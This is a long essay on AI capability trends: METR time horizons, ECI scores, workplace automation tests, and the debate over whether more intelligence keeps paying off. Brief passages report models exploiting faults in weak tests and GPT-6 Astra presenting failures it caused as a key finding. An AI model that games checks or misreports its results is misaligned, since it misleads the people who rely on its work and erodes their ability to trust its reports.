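*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, they grew a little over threefold a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on a new and harder set of checkable tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

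Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 when it came out in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, stood at 169 by then. Epoch AI had given it 166 in September, but scores can shift when new results enter the joint estimate, which is probably what happened here. Five points in about two months is faster than the usual 14 a year, which would have brought two or three. One model is not much of a trend, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later, as Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

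If the ECI rises 14 points a year while the time horizon doubles 3.3 times, each doubling corresponds to roughly four ECI points. Much the same progress therefore looks like a fairly straight line on an ECI chart and an increasingly steep curve on a chart of time horizons in hours.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the earlier data on four measures of capability, then compared how well they predicted the next six months of results. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and have improved two to three times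 as fast.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this unusual setting. But the data covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real acceleration.

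Two straight lines describe a single switch to a faster pace around the end of 2024, whereas in an intelligence explosion the pace would keep rising. Epoch AI could not rule out an explosion, since several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well as the two lines. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar result by fitting four growth curves to the time horizons. All four match the past data equally well but give very different forecasts. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four and now 3.6, as one would expect if progress were accelerating, but the single switch could also account for most of that change.

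### How far the measurements can be trusted

The scales are much better at ranking models than at measuring the gaps between them. When Cotra (2026) revisited her forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best measured time horizon had just risen from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about twelve, for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all previous progress combined, but it amounted to about one and a quarter doublings, which was good but not unprecedented. Both measures are valid, and the mathematics of the scale can't settle which better reflects what people care about.

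A steady rise on one scale becomes an accelerating rise on another if the second scale puts more distance between high scores. This weakens any argument for an intelligence explosion that rests only on the shape of a curve. Statements about particular tasks do not have this problem. If models could not do three-day programming jobs in 2025 and can do half of them now, that is a real change on any scale.

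The ECI and the time horizon may also share errors. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and they mostly choose tasks that are easy to grade. If both measures began rising faster in late 2024, this could be partly because both include many of the coding problems that reasoning models suddenly became good at. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

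Long tasks cause more practical problems. METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and in January 2026 it raised the number to 31 out of 228. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR also had no valid human completion time for 29 percent of the tasks, because it could not obtain one or too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, says that such estimates are more common among the long tasks. As a result, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

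Small decisions in the analysis affect the results more once models can complete nearly every task in the collection. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less. Adding tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing two people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one expert. At the current pace, models might be able to complete nearly all the new tasks within months.

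The most useful check on all this came at the end of November. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed a good deal more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, because METR averages only the successful attempts and people who give up would usually have needed longer. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

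The doubling time holds up so well because an error that halved every human time would also halve every horizon, and the newest model's horizon would still be the same multiple of last year's. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind, which outsiders cannot check: METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and recent progress would be even faster than the published trend.

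Nguyen and Fithian found an error of this kind at short horizons. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than a two-minute one, so a model can get from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases. The growth from GPT-4's four minutes to the first half-hour horizons therefore overstates what developers achieved. The more recent growth, from under an hour to more than a day, is not overstated in this way, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

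The speed of recent progress on the kind of task METR uses is fairly well established, but the exact time horizon of any one model is less certain. A horizon reported as "27 hours" could be anywhere from a long day to a couple of working weeks.

### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Reinforcement learning works best when developers can score a model's attempts quickly and accurately. If tests take ten seconds to run, one machine can grade more than 8,000 programs a day. But when a model proposes a new research direction, its developers may wait six months to learn whether the proposal was good, and they still won't know whether a failure came from the idea or from the people who carried it out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, uses the same example to explain why AI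 has improved most at coding and mathematics.

Developers can avoid the delay by having another AI model grade the work, but the results then depend on how that model grades. If it gives confident prose higher scores, training will produce confident prose, whether or not the underlying plans improve. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, unless it has a fault that a model can exploit. Models have occasionally tried to exploit faults in weaker tests.

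Checking also helps after training, because it can make a low success rate useful. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of proving some theorem on each attempt. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95 percent, and a proof checker will identify any correct proof. The same success rate can be nearly useless in management. If the model writes 300 business plans and three are excellent, someone has to read all 300 to find those three, and may not recognise them.

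### What the mathematical proofs show

AI systems have become much better at mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of research-level problems. AI systems have since helped solve problems that had no known answer. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

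The same month, an OpenAI system determined that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n^2.25. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The result contradicts what many researchers had expected, which was an exponent of 2.

Less famous problems give a better idea of the success rate. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That is a remarkably high rate for unsolved problems, and failed proofs do little harm once someone has identified them as failures. About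 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. Mathematicians still had to read the rest, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error.

These results show that a system trained on human writing can go beyond what people already knew. Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for generations, and the proofs needed new ideas as well as accurate calculation. But people had chosen the problems and stated precisely what would count as a solution. In most research, and in most other work, deciding what to attempt and recognising whether it has succeeded are a large part of the job.

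### Judgement and everyday work

METR has begun to test this other part. In one task, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it also included conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Scores on such tests are only as reliable as the raters' judgement, and philosophers often disagree.

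The models are getting better at these tasks too. METR rates the best recent evaluation designs, by models such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is unclear how a design could be above the bar and still not useful, but the bar may be a competent attempt, while a useful evaluation must also be worth running. Two verbal grades a year apart are too little to calculate a growth rate from, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

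In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the usual tools, and the staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

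Hong and colleagues stress that a 65 percent score is still a failed task. In every case, a human employee would have had to redo or revise the work. The remaining third may also be the hardest part. One model could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that anyone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Software tests might never reveal this kind of mistake, because the code ran correctly and the error was in the model's interpretation of the result.

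When Hong repeated the test in November, none of six models met the standard on any task. On research work, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

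Since October, Anthropic's best model had gained 17 points and OpenAI's best model had gained none, though both had advanced on the ECI. The test has few tasks and is graded by hand, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they suggest that models can improve on benchmarks without improving at real work, and that performance on real work can rise very quickly when the two improve together. The score may understate progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks from the test once a model can do them. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

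### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues describe this gap as a difference between narrow and broad capability. They define narrow capability as skill at the measurable parts of AI research, such as making a training program run faster, and broad capability as skill at the much wider range of economically valuable work. They point out that narrow capability alone could drive a strong loop from better AI to better AI research. AI systems might then quickly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

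They also consider a more restrictive possibility, that AI becomes excellent at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement that AI research needs. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is an artefact. If models lacked that "taste", a shortage of human judgement would limit the benefit of their gains in coding, and the loop would weaken even inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much acceleration one company has seen so far.

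The difference matters less if gains on checkable tasks spill over into other work, and there are good reasons to expect some spillover. A model that is strong on one benchmark is usually strong on others, so a single capability number can predict scores on many of them. Skills such as planning, keeping track of a long task and correcting mistakes should be useful well beyond programming. AI performance on METR's evaluation designs and Epoch AI's office tasks has improved, although neither has an automatic score that developers could easily train against.

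But the spillover is incomplete, even between subjects where answers are easy to check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the ECI by subject and gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1, which was two points behind GPT-6 Astra overall, led in software engineering with 167. Since scores can differ by a few points even between mathematics and programming, which have much in common, larger gaps between programming and office judgement are unsurprising.

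Records from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's work. At 80 percent success, the time horizon he derived from the ECI score of each company's model was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was only about 12 minutes.

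Some of this difference probably doesn't reflect ability. Work inside a company depends on conversations and habits that a model may never have seen, and some requests may be impossible for anyone. Naam also had to convert ECI scores into time horizons, which required further estimation. But OpenAI reported that its own models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so there is little doubt about the direction of the gap.

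How much a 33-fold gap affects the speed of take-off depends on whether AI's performance on real work trails the benchmarks by a fixed delay or improves more slowly. At METR's pace, a 33-fold increase takes about five doublings, or 18 months, so with a fixed delay the internal horizon would rise from 12 minutes to nearly seven hours in that time. If performance on real work improves more slowly, the gap will keep widening and benchmark trends will become a worse guide to real work. Naam's data favour slower growth, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. But four months at one company is a short record, and the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks points the other way.

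## Whether more intelligence keeps bringing better results

Rising scores on the ECI and on METR's tasks show that models are becoming more capable. People who fear a fast take-off usually also assume that extra intelligence will keep bringing better predictions, better inventions and more power over the world. Some sceptics reply that humans are already close to the limit of useful intelligence. Others think the world is too unpredictable, or its problems too hard, for any mind to do much better than people. If they are right, using cheaper chips and better algorithms to make AI more intelligent won't improve its results much.

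### From ape brains to human brains

The main evidence that more intelligence brings better results is the contrast Christiano had to explain, between chimpanzees and humans, who have walked on the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to analyze this contrast more exactly by treating the body as having limited resources to allocate.

The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a little extra energy did more good in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems until extra energy was equally useful in both. Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, freeing energy for the rest of the body. But during human evolution, brains became better designed and also grew about fourfold.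 Yudkowsky concludes that the better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

Returns to intelligence did not fall sharply as modern humans evolved. Nor did each step require exponentially more hardware, since a brain about four times as large was enough. Yudkowsky thinks better design explains most of the improvement, because organs can change size quickly and enlargement alone would not have taken five million years. This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which describe what happens when developers add compute without changing the method.

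The argument supports the view that more intelligence brings better results, but it gives no estimate of how much better. Natural selection also favours people who have more surviving children, who need not be the people who do the best science. John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person they had met, had one child. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky grants that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains recently. A sceptic could take this as a sign that extra intelligence stops helping beyond some point, but it could equally mean that cleverer people stopped having more surviving children, which has no bearing on machines.

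A comparison across species suggests that more brainpower can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that a fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse 71 million, yet a mouse hardly seems 284 times as intelligent. Cats have 760 million and humans 86 billion. Each extra neuron appears to add less than the one before, but the roughly hundredfold increase from cats to humans separates cats from a species that has remade the planet.

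### How much of this was culture

Like a chimpanzee, a human alone on an island could not build a rocket. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and language lets people pass on what they learn, so much of the credit for the Moon landing may belong to accumulated knowledge rather than to individual brains.

Yudkowsky first answers this objection by arguing that culture needs capable brains, since chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He then considers that language might still be a threshold that a species crosses only once. To illustrate his reasoning with numbers, if 100 million people each do one unit of thinking, their civilisation's power might depend on how many units they can combine. If they cannot communicate, they have only one unit to work with. If they can combine 1 percent of their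 thinking, they have a million units, and if they can combine 99 percent, they have 99 million. Going from nothing to 1 percent multiplies their power by a million, while going from 1 to 99 percent multiplies it by only 99. A thousand AIs that shared every thought perfectly would have 1,000 units, far too few to compete with a civilisation that combined even 1 percent of its thinking.

The printing press counts against this model. It arrived long after speech and writing, when people had supposedly already crossed the threshold, yet the growth that followed was faster than any before it. AIs that can copy skills to each other in seconds might bring a similar change.

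The objection makes the Moon landing weaker evidence for the power of a single brain. But it gives less support to a forecast of slow growth, because language models start with most of what people have published, so AI does not have to build a culture from nothing.

Some people also suspect there is a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything that any mind can. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing, since plenty of people try to learn linear algebra and fail. They could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain with a pencil and an endless strip of paper, but doing so wouldn't make them understand what he understood.

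### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, built his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* around culture and surroundings. His argument has five main premises:

1. All intelligence is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems.
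2. A mind develops only as far as its surroundings allow. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language.
3. Exceptional brains do not bring exceptional power. Otherwise, people with the highest IQs would be solving the great open problems and running the world.
4. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. No person could build a superhuman AI alone, and no AI will be able to build a better AI alone either.
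5. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for a long time, and progress has been roughly linear because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck.

Chollet concluded that AI would join this process without greatly changing its pace.

Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded. The no-free-lunch theorem is true, he wrote, but it averages over every conceivable world, including those without any patterns. He used coins to explain why this matters. A rule that goes back to the eighteenth century estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as:

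(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as 151/227, or about 67 percent. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, this estimate would be no better than always saying 50 percent, because even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip. In the real world, a coin that has favoured heads usually continues to do so, and the rule works for coins with almost any bias. A person is more general than the rule and would notice if heads and tails alternated, a pattern the rule cannot detect. Some minds are therefore more general than others in the world we live in, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that human minds are the most general possible.

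He had a similar answer about children who grow up in the wild. The part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly without light, because every ancestor grew up with light and there was no selection pressure to develop without it. An evolved brain's need for human company doesn't show that a designed brain would need it, or would need twenty years of it. He argued that geniuses also reveal little about what a very different mind could do, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Judging the limits of intelligence from human geniuses would be like concluding that nobody could reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee had failed to build a rocket.

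Yudkowsky's best example about the power of accumulated knowledge was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It had no human games to learn from, but after three days of playing against itself, it was far stronger than any human player. Large groups can also be surprisingly bad at combining their intelligence. Yudkowsky recalled a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online, led by four chess masters.

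Yudkowsky has the stronger arguments on the first three premises, but AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence against the fourth than he suggests. The rules of Go specify everything that can happen in a game, so the program could practise on as many simulated games as it needed, each with a clear winner. Biologists have no such simulator for a cell. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 are more like Go, because a computer can check a proof. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. Economists have tried to measure whether research itself faces diminishing returns, which is a separate question.

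### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet returned to the subject in March 2026 with a shorter argument, which the economist Noah Smith quotes at length on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to deal with new situations. It therefore has a maximum, although people imagine it can rise forever. Similarly, a power station that already turns 90 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity can produce at most a ninth more from the same fuel. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He says smart people are already close to the limit. He adds that machines will also have more speed, more memory and perfect recall, but that people can get most of these from tools.

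Chollet was objecting to talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, and a rough calculation supports that objection. *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* estimates that the range of human IQs, from about 55 to 145, corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in effective compute. That is 45 points for every tenfold increase, so even an IQ of 3,000 would take about 10⁶⁴ times as much effective compute as an average person has. The post suggests that this may be more than a civilisation could physically achieve with the entire output of its star.

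The same estimate is much less comforting about smaller gains. Another hundredfold increase in effective compute would put an AI as far above the cleverest people as they are above the least able. If effective compute grows about 8.6-fold a year, as the steeper slope for the ECI implies, that would take a little over two years. The comparison between models and people is loose, but it shows that AI could gain a very large lead over humans even if absurdly high IQs are impossible.

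Chollet's conclusion depends on how close people are to the limit, which he does not measure. Towell also challenges his claim about tools in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post replying to him. Towell points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once and will miss a pattern that exists only among all 500. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another's positions. Scientists with supercomputers worked on it for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold program learned to predict the resulting shapes.

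Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and use. But if every AI counts as a human tool, the claim that people with tools can match AI is true by definition, and we can't use it to predict how much difference AI will make.

Smith has some sympathy for Chollet, having suggested a similar limit a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao probably sounds like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, and perhaps nobody could do much better at that. Smith replies that AI might still transform the economy by combining roughly human intelligence with the ordinary strengths of computers, such as being easy to replicate and able to absorb huge amounts of detail.

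He gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among employees who don't always notice they are using them. An AI that received data from sensors throughout a factory might find and test such tricks much faster than people do, without being any cleverer.

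Smith also imagines what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complex for a person to grasp but regular enough for an AI to exploit. His best example is language. Linguists never found simple rules that would let a computer talk like a person, yet language models do it fluently. He hopes that plasma physics or economics might work the same way.

This seems more likely for plasma than for economics. Language models learned from trillions of words, and the language did not change in response. Economic patterns often change when people act on them, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes his main example, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had observed while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect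 higher prices, and the trade-off shifted. If an AI discovered a cloud law of the economy, the law might stop working once people began to use it.

### Irreducible error and the forecasting test

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are near the limit at many tasks for a different reason, which is that the outcomes are partly random. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes predictions meant to show whether AI was behaving like earlier technologies. In a passage that Smith quotes, they argue that many tasks have a high irreducible error, the kind of limit that the scaling laws include for predicting text.

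Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election, and nobody could extract anything more from the available information. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On average, someone who says 65 percent scores 0.2125, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 percent, scores 0.21. The person who says 65 percent has therefore made about 94 percent of the possible improvement over always saying 50 percent, and a superintelligence could gain only the remaining 6 percent.

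In a real election, however, nobody can tell whether 70 percent was the best possible forecast. Someone who understood the polls better might have been justified in saying 90. Irreducible error is very hard to distinguish from error that nobody has yet learned to remove, except by waiting to see whether someone removes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this testable. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that comes close to testing this. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team made up of the ten best AI bots, most of which are language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead:

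| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94 percent of the time. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

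AI has caught up just as quickly in other forecasting contests. In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. De Neufville describes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) how these results changed his mind. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since worked with a company that builds AI forecasters.

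Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, lists this among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature, because AI has so far mostly drawn level with trained people. If people are already near the limit of what can be forecast, the bots' score against them should settle around zero, and if they are not, it should become clearly positive. Two seasons of scores near zero are too few to tell which is true, especially as luck on individual questions is large enough to hide a small but real advantage.

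There are some hints that AI can outperform skilled human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of a forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander believes the claim. But making money on Kalshi requires beating the other traders, many of whom are not trained forecasters, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

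By November, Alexander (2026) considered traditional forecasting questions largely settled in AI's favour. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he turned to harder ones, such as conditional forecasts, which might estimate how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone who wants to use forecasts to gain power needs this kind, because they have to compare the likely results of different actions. He also notes that a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even if AI never surpasses their accuracy, matching it at a fraction of the price would be valuable.

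### How chaos limits prediction

Chaos limits some forecasts much more severely. In a chaotic system, a tiny mistake in measuring the present grows until the forecast is useless, even if the forecaster knows the exact laws that govern the system. Suppose the error doubles every two days:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/2)

If measurements become a thousand times more precise, the initial error takes about ten doublings (log₂ 1,000), or 20 days, to grow back to its old size. A forecaster who could see ten days ahead can then see 30. Seeing 50 days ahead would take measurements a million times more precise than the original ones, and 70 days would take a billion. More intelligence would not change these figures, because the error comes from the instruments.

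Intelligence can still help if part of the error comes from a poor model of the system. Some properties of a chaotic system also remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

People can sometimes control a process they can't predict. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will tip in a minute, but can keep it upright with small corrections. Gwern cites a remark, usually attributed to von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Von Neumann was lecturing on the weather in about 1950, and nobody controls the weather yet. A small push could redirect a storm, but to control the storm, someone would have to work out which push to give.

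### The argument from computational complexity

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a method for planning delivery routes takes twice as many steps for each additional stop. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle only ten more stops, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Ramez Naam, whose comparison of benchmarks with company records appeared above, used this kind of growth years ago to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern turns the general argument into a series of steps, of which these are the core:

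1. Most problems that an intelligent system has to solve become steeply harder as they grow.
2. Any system can therefore solve only small versions of them.
3. The best system can solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals can.
4. Slightly larger solutions bring only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Gwern thinks each of these is doubtful or false. Complexity results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest possible cases, and people rarely need those. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. Removing that last fraction of a percent can take enormous computing power, and a delivery company can do without it. Sometimes it is easier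 to change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees badly to follow.

Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, meaning how quickly a particular machine carries out each step. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a system that runs a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large as a slower one can in the same time. Go is computationally very hard in the technical sense, yet programs have overtaken every human player.

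Gwern's most interesting reply is about small advantages. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen reached a peak rating of 2882, while the best chess program of 2016 had a rating of 3358. The standard formula for the program's expected score in each game is:

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

If we ignore draws, the program would win 94 percent of single games and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, because a slight edge on each move adds up over a game and then over a match.

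Chess is a contest, so being slightly better than the opponent is enough to win everything. Investors, armies and companies often compete in the same way. By contrast, a drug that works 1 percent better brings roughly 1 percent more benefit, because a disease isn't a competitor. The value of small edges is therefore a stronger reason to fear that AI will gain power over people than to hope for or fear very fast technological progress.

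Small improvements can also matter a great deal without an opponent, if a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. Suppose that one mistake costs $1 million and that mistakes happen independently:

| Chance of a mistake | Expected loss on a single decision | Steps the system can take with a 90% chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 1 |
| 1% | $10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 105 |
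| 0.01% | $100 | 1,053 |

Each tenfold improvement in reliability saves much less money on single decisions than the one before, but still makes the longest manageable task about ten times as long. Returns can therefore diminish steeply on one measure and not at all on the other. This may partly explain why time horizons have risen so quickly while scores on short questions have levelled off near 100 percent.

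### Problems with a low ceiling and problems without one

The benefit of more intelligence depends largely on a problem's ceiling, the best performance possible. The ceiling is very low in noughts and crosses, where two careful children will always draw and a superintelligence could do no better against them. Chess must have a ceiling too, since perfect play exists in principle, but we know from chess programs that it is far above the level of the best humans. Mathematics has no obvious ceiling, because there are always more theorems to prove. In forecasting, the ceiling depends on how much of the future can be predicted from the available data, and it may or may not be near the level of a good human team.

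Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence, and expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. Even a system with no particular weaknesses can be expected to outperform people by more on some tasks than on others, because some tasks leave less room for improvement. It would be far ahead of people at chess but level with them at noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly.

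Results far above human level can still be understandable. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim observes that a superhuman chess program still plays chess, and that people can mostly follow its games. He leaves open whether people could also follow results in less bounded fields.

Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, offers a useful rule for telling where more intelligence has a lot of room to improve results. He argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts, and that it does so extremely well in fields such as programming and mathematics, where the gaps behave regularly. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a more intelligent reasoner still has to collect new facts.

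A more intelligent reasoner may need far fewer experiments. Finding the one correct explanation among a million would take about 500,000 tests on average if each test checked a single explanation, but 20 would be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, and each may still take months. Where they can rule out many explanations at once, choosing them well might save more time than any improvement in predicting their results.

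## Diminishing returns to research and the condition for runaway growth

Discoveries usually get harder to make as a field matures, which matters for Good's argument that better machines will design still better ones. Suppose each improvement makes AI researchers 10 percent more productive. Progress slows down if each improvement also makes the next one 20 percent harder to find, but speeds up if the next one is only 5 percent harder. Economists have an equation that compares these two effects, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters for AI.

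### The research equation

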